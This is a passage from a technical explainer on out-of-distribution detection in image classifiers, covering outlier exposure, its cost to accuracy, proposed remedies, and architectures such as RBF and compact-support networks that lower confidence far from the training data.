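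These accuracies all come from training runs that worked, and several others failed. When λ and the learning rate were both too high, outlier exposure made the network give nearly uniform predictions on the leaves themselves. An early version of WOODS lost 20% of its validation accuracy before Shah slowed some of its updates and capped the weight of one of its penalties. Outlier exposure from the start of training, which had improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, did not converge stably on the much smaller leaf dataset, so Shah had to start from a trained classifier and lower the learning rate. Someone who applies negative training to a new problem may therefore lose far more accuracy than the table shows until they find suitable settings.

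### Familiar objects that look different

The ordinary test set contains few images with covariate shift, such as blurred photographs of known classes, so clean accuracy may not reflect a drop in accuracy on such images.

Li and colleagues tested for this with their CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over three training runs. They used three sets of shifted images:

- STL-10, a separate collection of photographs, from which they kept the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10
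- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10
- CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, noise and heavy compression

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. An ideal network trained with the uniform target would become less confident about a shifted image but still rank the right class first. This network ranked the wrong class first more often, so ignoring its confidence would not recover the lost accuracy.

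The choice of outliers may have made the loss unusually large. The outliers came from ImageNet, as did STL-10's photographs and many of CINIC-10's. The network may have learned to treat the look of a scaled-down ImageNet photograph as a sign that an image belongs to none of the classes, even when it shows a truck. Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10, so their network had less opportunity to learn such a cue. But the look of ImageNet photographs can't explain a loss on the corrupted images, which are altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report accuracy under covariate shift, so their network could have had a similar weakness despite its higher accuracy on clean images.

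How serious this is depends on what users want from the system. Li and colleagues give the example of medical images from another hospital, which a doctor would usually want the classifier to label correctly rather than flag as unfamiliar. In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues similarly define an ideal system as one that correctly labels shifted images of known classes and rejects images of unknown ones. A network that gets better at rejecting unknown classes but worse at labelling shifted images can score higher on a detection benchmark and be less useful in practice.

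### Accuracy after rejection

Researchers normally calculate clean accuracy from the network's best guess for every ordinary image, including images the finished system would reject for low confidence. Accounting for these rejections changes the accuracy figure, and there is more than one way to report it.

Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary photographs correctly. The designer then sets a confidence threshold that rejects 500 of the photographs, with these invented results:

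| | Correct best guess | Wrong best guess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,200 | 300 | 9,500 |
| Rejected | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Clean accuracy is still 95.0%, because it ignores the threshold. Among the accepted photographs, accuracy is 9,200 out of 9,500, or 96.8%. But the system accepts and correctly labels only 92.0% of all ordinary photographs. The threshold makes the system's answers more reliable but reduces the number of correct ones. Someone who has to examine every rejected photograph by hand will care about the 92.0%, while someone who can discard them may prefer the 96.8%.

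Negative training can greatly increase useful accuracy by the last of these measures, even when clean accuracy falls slightly. We can estimate the effect from the CIFAR-10 results of Hendrycks and colleagues, who set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Averaged over their test sets, the ordinary network accepted 65.1% of ordinary images, and the network with ten extra epochs of outlier exposure accepted 90.5%.

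The share that is both accepted and correct can't be higher than the share accepted. It also can't be lower than the share accepted minus the network's error rate, which is the result if the network accepts every image it gets wrong. This gives the following ranges:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary images accepted | Accepted and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 65.1% | 59.9% to 65.1% |
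| OE in ten extra epochs | 94.7% | 90.5% | 85.2% to 90.5% |
| OE from the start | 95.7% | 93.9% | 89.6% to 93.9% |

The network that lost 0.11 points of clean accuracy gained at least 20 points of accuracy after rejection. However, these averages use a separate threshold for each kind of OOD input, which a deployed system can't do.

Outlier exposure didn't improve the Places365 classifier's detection of unfamiliar types of scene. The classifier accepted only about one in eight ordinary images, both before and after outlier exposure. In a case like this, there is no benefit to offset even a small loss of clean accuracy.

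If the designer retrains a network but keeps the old confidence threshold, the system may reject more ordinary images. Hein and colleagues found that mean confidence on ordinary CIFAR-100 images fell from 75.1% to 73.4% with CEDA and 72.8% with ACET. A drop of about two points could matter if many images lie close to the threshold. The designer has to choose the threshold again using ordinary images that the network hasn't trained on.

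### Spotting the network's own mistakes

Confidence thresholds can also catch ordinary images that the classifier is likely to mislabel. For example, a doctor might check every diagnosis with a confidence below 90%, whether or not the image is unusual. If negative training makes confidence a better sign of unfamiliar inputs, it might also make confidence a better sign of mistakes.

*OpenMix* (2023), a paper on detecting misclassified images, reports that outlier exposure gives no such improvement.

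In an invented example, a network labels 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary images correctly. A threshold that accepts 9,025 of the correct labels also accepts 150 of the 500 wrong ones, so 1.6% of the accepted labels are wrong. If outlier exposure brings no gain, a threshold that accepts as many correct labels will still accept at least 150 wrong ones, however many unfamiliar images the system rejects. All these images show familiar classes, so a test of OOD detection would not reveal the problem.

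Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting misclassified ones require different signals. A cat photographed from an odd angle may be clearly unlike any web photograph in the outlier set and still be easy to confuse with a dog. Training a network to keep its confidence high on anything that looks like ordinary data therefore doesn't necessarily make that confidence a better guide to which ordinary images it has misclassified.

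### Are accuracy and detection opposed in general?

Many researchers have assumed that more accurate classifiers are also better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. If better detection always reduced accuracy, we would instead expect the most accurate networks to be the worst detectors.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this assumption on 56 ImageNet classifiers. All were ResNet-50s, so differences in architecture or size could not affect the comparison. Their training differed, for example in whether the images were distorted, mixed together or adversarially altered. Krumpl and colleagues paired each classifier with each of 21 detectors and tested every pair on eight sets of OOD images, from unfamiliar animals to handwritten digits.

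Across all the networks, the Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection was 0.04. This correlation is 1 if the more accurate network is always the better detector, −1 if it is always the worse one, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Among networks with accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.19%, detection improved with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, detection declined very slightly as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.082.

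Most of the networks in the lower range were trained on adversarially altered images, which reduces both clean accuracy and the gaps between logits. Those in the upper range used more elaborate training methods. Some of these methods, such as averaging pairs of training images and their labels, narrow the range of the largest logits and make ordinary and OOD inputs overlap more. Detectors that depend on particular activation patterns in the standard network declined the most, while some others hardly declined at all.

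Mistakes on ordinary images account for part of the link between accuracy and detection. Using the softmax baseline, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.72% when they compared OOD images with correctly classified ordinary ones, but only 67.70% when they compared them with misclassified ones. A network that makes fewer mistakes has fewer ordinary images that are easily confused with OOD inputs. The overall AUROC is an average of these two figures, weighted by the network's accuracy *A*:

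AUROC = *A* × 90.7% + (1 − *A*) × 67.7%

At an accuracy of 76.2%, this gives an AUROC of 85.2%. Raising accuracy to 81.2%, a large improvement on ImageNet, would raise AUROC to only 86.4% if nothing else changed. A change in training that alters the logits or features can easily have a larger effect on AUROC.

Some detectors also depend more than others on the network classifying images correctly. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers with those of the training data, had almost the same AUROC on correctly and incorrectly classified images (89.67% and 89.66%). But its AUROC for telling correct labels from wrong ones was 50.03%, no better than guessing, compared with 84.75% for the softmax baseline. A system that uses GRAM to reject unfamiliar inputs would need another score to detect misclassified images.

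None of the 56 networks was trained to detect OOD inputs, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost through negative training. It does show that a given change in accuracy doesn't always come with the same change in detection, even for a single architecture and dataset. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 54 ImageNet networks of various designs. Detection with the softmax baseline rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75% accuracy, and varied much more among networks above that.

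Wang and colleagues tested outlier exposure on ImageNet and on images of birds, cars and aircraft. They reported that accuracy and detection were negatively correlated on these larger problems. Krumpl and colleagues think this is because the study covered a narrow range of networks and left out the less accurate ones, for which accuracy and detection improve together.

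## Why accuracy falls, and ways to lose less

A common argument holds that a classifier can't learn to reject unfamiliar inputs without getting worse at its main task. It has four premises:

- Some negative examples look like ordinary data, so the network gets conflicting instructions about them.
- Training negative examples towards equal probabilities also shrinks the gaps between classes on ordinary images.
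- The features that separate ordinary images from negative examples are not the ones that separate the classes.
- A network has limited capacity, so whatever it uses for negative examples is lost to the ordinary classes.

Even if all four are true, accuracy doesn't have to fall when training uses a uniform target. The formula for the ideal classifier's output showed that it still ranks the right class first, so any loss must come from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect optimisation, and better training could in principle recover it. With a reject class, even the ideal classifier rejects some inputs it would otherwise label correctly.

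A remedy avoids the tradeoff if it restores the accuracy of ordinary training and keeps the improvement in detection. Several proposed remedies only replace the loss of accuracy with another loss, usually worse detection.

### Negative examples that look like real data

For the earlier cat image, which is equally common among labelled and negative examples, the ideal gap between the logits of "cat" and any other class is 4.4 with ordinary training but only 2.2 with the uniform target. A real network only approximates these values, and an error in its logits is more likely to reverse the smaller gap. Overlap between labelled and negative examples can therefore reduce accuracy on difficult images, even though the ideal prediction stays the same.

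Accuracy can fall even when the outliers show none of the ordinary classes. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the OpenOOD benchmark, whose training outliers share no categories with the ordinary data. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 95.06% to 94.63% on CIFAR-10, from 77.25% to 76.84% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.37% to 85.78% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR losses are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the ImageNet-200 loss is about five times that variation. The outliers may still have resembled ordinary images in other ways, such as their backgrounds.

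If overlap were the main cause, a reject class should lower accuracy more than the uniform target does. In the same comparison, a method with a reject class was less accurate than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 (93.83%) and CIFAR-100 (75.96%), but more accurate on ImageNet-200 (86.27%).

The simplest remedy for overlap is a smaller λ. In the cat example, halving λ raises the ideal probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.63. But a smaller λ also weakens detection, as it did for Bitterwolf and colleagues on CIFAR-100.

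### Smaller gaps between classes

For the coffee stain with logits of 4, 1 and 0, one step towards the uniform target shrinks the gap between "cat" and "dog" from 3 to 2.11. Wan and colleagues prove that a small enough step never widens the gap between any two classes on a negative example, and call the result over-softening. Because the classifier uses the same weights for every input, the gaps on ordinary images may shrink too. Accuracy falls only if they shrink unevenly, so that a wrong class overtakes the right one. Halving every logit, for example, leaves the top label unchanged.

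They also give a theorem about detection. It defines separation as the average confidence on ordinary inputs minus the average confidence on OOD inputs. Let *μ*ᵢₙ and *μ*ₒᵤₜ be the average gaps between the two largest logits on each kind of input, let *v* be the variance of that gap on OOD inputs, and let

*g* = 1 / (1 + (*K* − 1)e^(−*μ*ₒᵤₜ))

This is the lowest confidence possible with a gap of *μ*ₒᵤₜ, which occurs when all the other classes tie for second place. The theorem, with its terms regrouped, is then

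separation ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−*μ*ᵢₙ)) − *g* − ½*g*(1 − *g*)*v* + *R*

The proof covers detectors that use softmax confidence. It assumes that *μ*ₒᵤₜ is at most log(*K* − 1), or 2.2 with ten classes, and that the gaps on ordinary inputs are not negative, which is true by definition. *R* contains the approximation errors, which the proof does not bound. One of them, a correction to the variance term, can be as large as the term itself.

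Wan and colleagues conclude that shrinking the gaps on OOD inputs increases the separation up to a point, and that shrinking them too far reduces it. Their formula doesn't support the second claim. If we ignore *R* and assume ten classes, a *μ*ᵢₙ of 5 and a *v* of 1, the bound is 0.42 when *μ*ₒᵤₜ is 2 and 0.67 when it is 1. If the network gives every class the same probability on every OOD input, *μ*ₒᵤₜ and *v* are both zero and the bound reaches its highest value, 0.89. Shrinking the OOD gaps too far could still do harm by reducing *μ*ᵢₙ, but the theorem doesn't cover how one gap affects the other. It doesn't cover accuracy either, so the case for softer labels rests on experiments.

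The proposed remedy, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a flatter version of the network's own output. It divides the logits by a temperature *T*, which is learned during training and kept between 1 and 10. One loss pulls the flattened output towards equal probabilities, and another pulls the actual output towards the flattened one. With *T* = 2, the target for the coffee stain is 73.6% cat, 16.4% dog and 10.0% horse, and a step of size one shrinks the gap between "cat" and "dog" only to 2.68. The rationale is that a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and training a network to ignore this may give it worse features.

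| Ordinary data | Ordinary training | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 94.63% | 94.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 76.84% | 76.90% |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 85.78% | 86.49% |

AOE removed the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-200 and recovered less than half of it on the other two datasets. It also accepted fewer OOD inputs than outlier exposure. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, its acceptance rate for OOD inputs was 0.6 to 8.7 percentage points lower on both near and far test sets for all three datasets.

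It is less clear that AOE helps accuracy by preserving resemblances between classes, such as buses and trucks. When Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels instead, accuracy was slightly higher than with AOE on CIFAR-100 (77.10%) and slightly lower on CIFAR-10 (94.48%). They also note that AOE has less advantage when the outliers are very different from all the ordinary classes, because its labels are then nearly uniform.

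### Holding confidence up on ordinary images

Another way to protect the gaps is to penalise the network when its confidence on ordinary images drifts. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first train a network normally and record its training accuracy. They then fine-tune it with two extra losses:

- on labelled images, the squared difference between the recorded training accuracy and the network's average confidence
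- on outliers, the sum over all classes of the distance between each probability and 1/*K*

If the training accuracy is 99% and outlier training has lowered average confidence to 90%, the confidence loss pushes it back up.

The table shows clean accuracy and, in brackets, the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

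| Ordinary data | Ordinary training | Outlier loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% (34.9%) | 92.72% (8.9%) | 93.86% (6.6%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.73% (62.7%) | 71.29% (26.8%) | 73.14% (28.9%) |

Confidence control recovered 59% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. This supports the premise about shrinking gaps, since a loss that only raises or lowers confidence on ordinary images probably wouldn't otherwise change so many labels.

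However, the outlier loss had already reduced accuracy by an unusually large amount. Even with confidence control, the CIFAR-10 network lost 0.79 points, against 0.11 for the fine-tuned network of Hendrycks and colleagues. This may be because the usual cross-entropy pushes the output towards equal probabilities less strongly as it becomes even, while this loss keeps pushing strongly until the output is almost exactly even. Papadopoulos and colleagues got better detection than ordinary outlier exposure, with false alarms of 6.6% against 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 28.9% against 38.5% on CIFAR-100. The complete method therefore gives up more accuracy for better detection, which may be worthwhile.

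### Conflicting features

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, looked for the conflict inside the network and proposed three causes.

Cross-entropy and the energy loss can push the same logit in opposite directions. For example, a photograph labelled "cat" might have logits of 4 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for a third class. Cross-entropy lowers the "dog" logit, and its derivative with respect to that logit is 0.047. For labelled images, energy training lowers the energy by raising every logit, so its derivative for "dog" is −0.047. If both losses have the same weight, these two derivatives cancel exactly. This example uses a simplified energy loss without margins. In the original version, the upward push stops once the energy is low enough.

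A logit is also a poor measure of how typical an input is. It depends on how far the features lie to one side of a plane, so an outlier much farther to that side than any cat image can have a higher "cat" logit than a typical cat image.

Finally, the uniform target moves the features of outliers into the space between the classes. On the way, they may pass through regions that ordinary images occupy, where the network has to give opposite answers for similar features. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional simulation and plots of real features, but don't measure how much it lowers accuracy.

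Their remedy, in-distribution compatible outlier exposure (ICE), changes the last layer so that the score for each class depends on the distance between the features and a learned class centre. Training moves the features of labelled images towards their own class centre and those of outliers away from the nearest centre. The outlier loss is −log(1 − e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the squared distance to that nearest centre, scaled by the learned spread of the features. The loss is 2.35 at *d* = 0.1 but only 0.05 at *d* = 3, so distant outliers have little effect.

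| Ordinary data | Outliers added | Ordinary training | OE | Energy | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | In ten extra epochs | 95.11% | 95.23% | 95.88% | 96.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | From the start | 95.11% | 94.88% | 94.13% | 96.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | From the start | 76.01% | 75.82% | 75.75% | 77.74% |

ICE was more accurate than ordinary training in every row. Compared with outlier exposure, its detection was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and mixed on CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 90.5% to 90.9% but FPR95, an error rate under either definition, worsened from 31.8% to 35.0%. On these small images, ICE comes close to eliminating the trade-off between accuracy and detection.

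The conflict between gradients seems to matter most. When Wu and colleagues changed only the last layer of the CIFAR-10 energy network, accuracy fell slightly, from 94.13% to 93.95%. Switching to independent sigmoid outputs, which avoids the conflict, raised it to 95.81%. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with outliers, since Shah's apple-leaf classifier also became more accurate with sigmoids when it had no negative examples. The comparison also lacks a network that uses ICE's class centres without outliers, so it isn't clear how much of ICE's gain comes from learning tighter classes.

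### Detecting outliers without changing the class outputs

If the two tasks need different features, the network could use a separate part of its feature space for each. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RecOE, which learns one subspace that captures how the features of ordinary images vary and another that does the same for outliers. Projecting a feature vector onto a subspace discards part of it, and the squared length of the discarded part is the reconstruction error. The detector's score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ordinary one.

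Suppose the features have two dimensions, with the horizontal axis as the ordinary subspace and the vertical axis as the outlier subspace. The vector (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.36 in the ordinary subspace and 0.64 in the outlier subspace. Its score is the difference, 0.28, which suggests an ordinary image. Training aims to give each kind of image a small error in its own subspace and a large one in the other. It doesn't require equal class probabilities for outliers, but the extra losses still change the features that the classifier uses.

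On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.84% with ordinary training, 94.51% with outlier exposure and 94.65% with RecOE, so RecOE recovered less than half of the 0.33-point loss. It improved detection far more. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the RecOE network accepted 4.4% of OOD inputs, compared with 13.8% for outlier exposure.

In a harder test, Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ordinary data and 800 others as outliers. Compared with outlier exposure, RecOE raised accuracy from 77.26% to 78.90% and cut the share of OOD inputs accepted from 69.17% to 63.57%, but AUROC fell from 85.78% to 80.78%. RecOE was better at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, so it must have been worse at some stricter ones. Outlier exposure might work better where rejecting more ordinary images is acceptable. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so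 it doesn't show whether RecOE removed the loss of accuracy or only reduced it.

A simpler version of RecOE can't reduce classification accuracy, because it freezes a trained classifier and learns only the two subspaces, which leaves the class outputs unchanged. With the full ImageNet as ordinary data, this version accepted 46.8% of OOD inputs, compared with 61.9% for a network whose layers were all fine-tuned with outlier exposure. Training the whole network with RecOE lowered the figure to 36.3%. The features that separate classes evidently contain much of the information needed to recognise OOD inputs, although training them for both tasks helps.

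This experiment's accuracy figures are of little use for measuring how much accuracy the rejection training loses. The frozen classifier's accuracy was 68.72%, well below the 76.19% of a standard ResNet-50. Four epochs of fine-tuning raised it to 75.90% with outlier exposure and 75.69% with RecOE, but most of the increase probably came from more training on labelled images. The frozen version keeps the accuracy of the classifier it started from, although Shen and colleagues describe it as less accurate. A separately trained detector with a certificate, covered in a later section, preserves accuracy in the same way.

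*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also moves part of the work out of the classifier, but still trains the classifier's features. It makes negative examples by averaging the features of ordinary images from different classes. An auxiliary output, discarded after training, helps the network give these mixtures shorter feature vectors than ordinary images. Accuracy fell from 95.22% to 95.08% on CIFAR-10, but rose from 77.19% to 78.89% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.37% to 86.60% on ImageNet-200.

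On CIFAR-100, doubling the weight of the outlier loss from its default lowered accuracy by 1.23%, and halving it lowered accuracy by 0.77%. A smaller weight therefore doesn't always preserve more accuracy, at least when training on the negative examples also improves the features for ordinary images.

### Capacity and the training schedule

A direct test of limited capacity would train networks of several sizes with and without negative examples, and check whether larger networks lose less accuracy. Results for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 suggest they may not. Wu and colleagues used a network five times as wide as Hendrycks and colleagues did, with the same web photographs as negative examples. When both groups included these photographs from the start of training, the wide network lost 0.23 points of accuracy and the narrow one gained 0.90. Other differences in training could explain this.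 But ICE raised the wide network's accuracy above that of ordinary training with only a small change to the last layer, so a lack of capacity can't have caused its loss.

The same two experiments gave opposite results on when to introduce outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues got higher accuracy by including them from the start than by fine-tuning with them for ten extra epochs, while Wu and colleagues found the reverse. Starting early therefore doesn't reliably protect accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller accuracy loss from fine-tuning to its low learning rate, which changes the network less. But fine-tuning also improved detection less, with an AUROC of 98.4%, against 99.0% when outliers were included from the start.

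Another approach changes the weights after training. Weight averaging combines copies of a network saved at different points in training, which often improves accuracy on new data. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) uses a version that learns how much each copy contributes to the average. Earlier work had linked overconfidence on OOD inputs to the largest component of a weight matrix, which is the single pattern of weights with the most effect. Shinohara and Aizawa therefore train this component of the last layer separately from the rest of the network.

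| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Fine-tuning | Averaging | Corrected averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outliers | 73.94% | 72.55% | 75.04% |
| With outlier exposure | 73.94% | 69.94% | 72.69% |

With outlier exposure, the correction recovered most of the accuracy that averaging had lost, but the network was still less accurate than one with ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network was equally accurate whether or not it was trained with outliers, so on these figures outlier exposure caused no loss that averaging could repair. Corrected averaging improved detection by softmax confidence, raising AUROC over fine-tuning by two to four percentage points on three test sets, but a detector based on distances between features got worse on all three.

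### Accuracy on shifted images

Clean accuracy can recover while accuracy on blurred or noisy images remains low. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that rejecting unfamiliar objects conflicts with recognising familiar ones under covariate shift. They found that some leading detection methods lost about 15% of their accuracy when the images contained even slight noise. Their theorem states that

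error on shifted images ≥ *C* − √2 × (detection loss − log *K*)^½ − 2*d*

The error is the average cross-entropy on shifted images of known classes. The detection loss is the average uniform-target loss on test images of unknown classes, and its minimum is log *K*. Lowering the detection loss makes the middle term smaller, which raises the minimum possible error. *C* is a constant that depends on the data and the family of networks.

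The result depends on *d*, which measures how differently networks in the family can behave on the two kinds of image. Any two networks' predictions differ by some average amount on each kind of image, and *d* is the largest difference between those two averages that any pair of networks can produce. It can't exceed 1. If *d* is large, the bound may fall below zero and place no limit on the error. Zhang, Feng and colleagues consider a small *d* realistic because unfamiliar images are so varied that some will resemble shifted images of known classes. But *d* compares whole distributions, so a few similar images don't make it small. A flexible enough network may be able to treat most blurred dogs differently from most unfamiliar objects.

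The theorem also doesn't prove that accuracy falls. If negative training lowers the probability of the right class from 0.90 to 0.50, cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.69, but the predicted label is still correct. The measured losses in accuracy and the drop that Li and colleagues found on shifted images are better evidence of a conflict.

Accuracy may fall partly because detectors react to unfamiliar appearance, as they did in the OpenOOD tests and, earlier, in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose training separate measures of uncertainty for detection and classification, so that flagging an unfamiliar object doesn't require uncertain class probabilities. They report that their method detects OOD inputs as well as the best alternatives without losing accuracy on shifted images. If this result holds more widely, the conflict comes from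 using one output for both tasks, not from rejection itself.

How much of this accuracy is worth protecting depends on the shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible. If blur completely hides a dog, the classifier should reject the photograph even though its label hasn't changed.

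## Architectures that lower confidence away from the data

Negative training lowers confidence on inputs that resemble its examples, but no set of examples can cover the whole input space. Some researchers instead design the network so that its confidence falls with distance from the training data. They do so because the mathematics of the standard design makes it almost always extremely confident on inputs far enough from the training data, whatever that data is.

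### Confidence along a ray

Most of the image classifiers described so far are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network becomes as confident as you like if an input moves far enough in almost any direction. The proof has four steps:

1. Fix which units are on (positive) and which are off. Each unit then either passes its input on or outputs zero, so every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A network with *N* units has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions, and the network is linear in this sense within each.
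2. Take an input *x* and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor *t*. The inputs *tx* lie on a ray. Every region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class *k* is *s*ₖ*t* + *a*ₖ, where the slope *s*ₖ and the constant *a*ₖ no longer change. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, one logit pulls away from all the others at a constant rate.
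4. The gaps between this logit and the others grow without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, so ties can occur only along a negligible share of directions. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition, unless its output is constant.

With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the logits. If the gap is 0.1*t*, the confidence is 0.73 at *t* = 10, 0.993 at *t* = 50 and 0.99995 at *t* = 100. Temperature scaling only postpones this rise, since dividing the logits by 10 produces the same confidences at ten times the distance. In the theorem, a reject class is like any other class, so its logit may have the steepest slope, as Vernekar and colleagues hoped, but this is not guaranteed.

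The theorem covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky versions of ReLU, and the usual kinds of pooling, but not layer normalisation, which is common in transformers and rescales the values in a layer to a standard size for every input. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the logits after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. But bounded logits can still give high confidence. If the largest possible gap between logits is 10, a two-class network can reach 99.995%.

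The theorem's main limit for image classifiers is that pixel values run only from 0 to 1. A ray soon leaves this box of possible images, and the theorem guarantees nothing about confidence inside the box.

### Multiplying the pixels of noise

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on their own networks. They generated images of uniform noise, multiplied every pixel value by the same factor, and looked for the smallest factor, at least 1, that raised a network's confidence to 99.9%. Most of the resulting inputs lie outside the box. In a second test, they set every value above 1 back to 1 and counted how often the network was still more than 95% confident. They compared ordinary training with ACET, which trains on the image near each noise image that makes the network most confident.

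| | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Confident after clipping, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Confident after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

ACET networks also reached 99.9% confidence far enough from the data, as the theorem predicts. Training on noise greatly increased the distance at which this happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10, increased it less on the house-number dataset, and did not increase it on CIFAR-100.

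The clipped images are more worrying in practice because a camera could in principle produce them. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of the pixel values above 1, so clipping leaves an almost white image with scattered specks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave nearly all of these images a confident label, so limiting pixels to the valid range does little to protect an ordinary network. ACET gave much more protection, except on house numbers, where half the clipped images still got a confident label.

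Hein and colleagues conclude that high confidence far from the data is a flaw of the architecture, and that only a different architecture can remove it.

### Units that respond only near stored points

A radial basis function (RBF) network, a much older design, doesn't have this flaw. It stores a set of points *x*ₗ, often training examples, and each unit responds more weakly the further an input is from its point. The logit of class *k* is

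*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σₗ *a*ₖₗ e^(−γ‖*x* − *x*ₗ‖²)

where *a*ₖₗ is the weight of point *l* for class *k*, and γ sets how quickly the response fades. Far from every stored point, all the logits are close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal.

Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let *r* be the distance to the nearest stored point, and let *A* be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Two logits can then differ by at most *A*e^(−γ*r*²). If this is no more than log(1 + *K*ε), every class probability is within ε of 1/*K*. Solving for the distance gives

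*r*² ≥ (1/γ) log( *A* / log(1 + *K*ε) )

With ten classes, γ = 1 and *A* = 100, the bound requires a distance of 2.35 to keep the confidence below 15% (ε = 0.05). Weights a hundred times larger would raise it only to 3.18, because the response fades so fast with distance.

RBF networks classify much less well than ordinary networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a shallow one on MNIST, and its average confidence on ordinary digits was only 60.6%. When they altered the digits adversarially, it mislabelled 55.4% of them, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%. Its outputs don't have to add up to one, so they can all be near zero. An RBF unit compares an input with one particular image, pixel by pixel, so a digit shifted slightly to one side may be far from that image. An ordinary unit responds to everything in a certain direction, so it generalises better but also responds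 to meaningless inputs.

Deep networks cope with shifts and distortions by computing better features, which is a reason to make RBF networks deep. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deep RBF networks, along with other designs based on quadratic units, but every model that resisted adversarial changes had a high error rate even on its training data. One reason is that the gradient shrinks with the response. With γ = 1, a unit at a distance of 5 from an example responds with about 10⁻¹¹, so the optimiser gets almost no information about where to move the stored point.

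### Neurons that output zero outside a ball

Barbu and Mou (2021), in *The Compact Support Neural Network*, avoid this difficulty by starting with a trained ordinary network and bending its neurons gradually. Leaving out an optional constant, their neuron outputs

max(0, *s*(*R* − ‖*x*‖² − ‖*w*‖²) + 2*w*·*x*)

where *x* is the neuron's input, *w* its weights, *R* a learned number and *s* a shape parameter between 0 and 1. At *s* = 0 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron, which responds to half of the space. At *s* = 1 it becomes max(0, *R* − ‖*x* − *w*‖²), which is positive only within a distance of √*R* from *w*. For values in between, the neuron responds inside a ball centred at *w*/*s*, with squared radius

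*R* + ‖*w*‖²(1/*s*² − 1)

If *w* has length 1 and *R* is 0.01, the radius is 1.73 at *s* = 0.5, 0.49 at *s* = 0.9 and 0.1 at *s* = 1. A layer of these neurons comes just before the output layer, which has no bias terms. If an input's features fall outside every ball, all the logits are therefore zero and every class gets the same probability.

Barbu and Mou first freeze the earlier layers and train the new layer for 500 epochs, raising *s* in small steps. They then train the whole network for a few more epochs. In practice, they stop before *s* reaches 1. On real data, the error rate stays flat at first as *s* increases and then rises, because points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are far apart and small balls can't cover them.

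The guarantee applies to features rather than images. The earlier layers are ordinary, and Barbu and Mou acknowledge that these layers can map an unfamiliar image to a point inside a ball, where it may get a confident label.

### Keeping unfamiliar features apart

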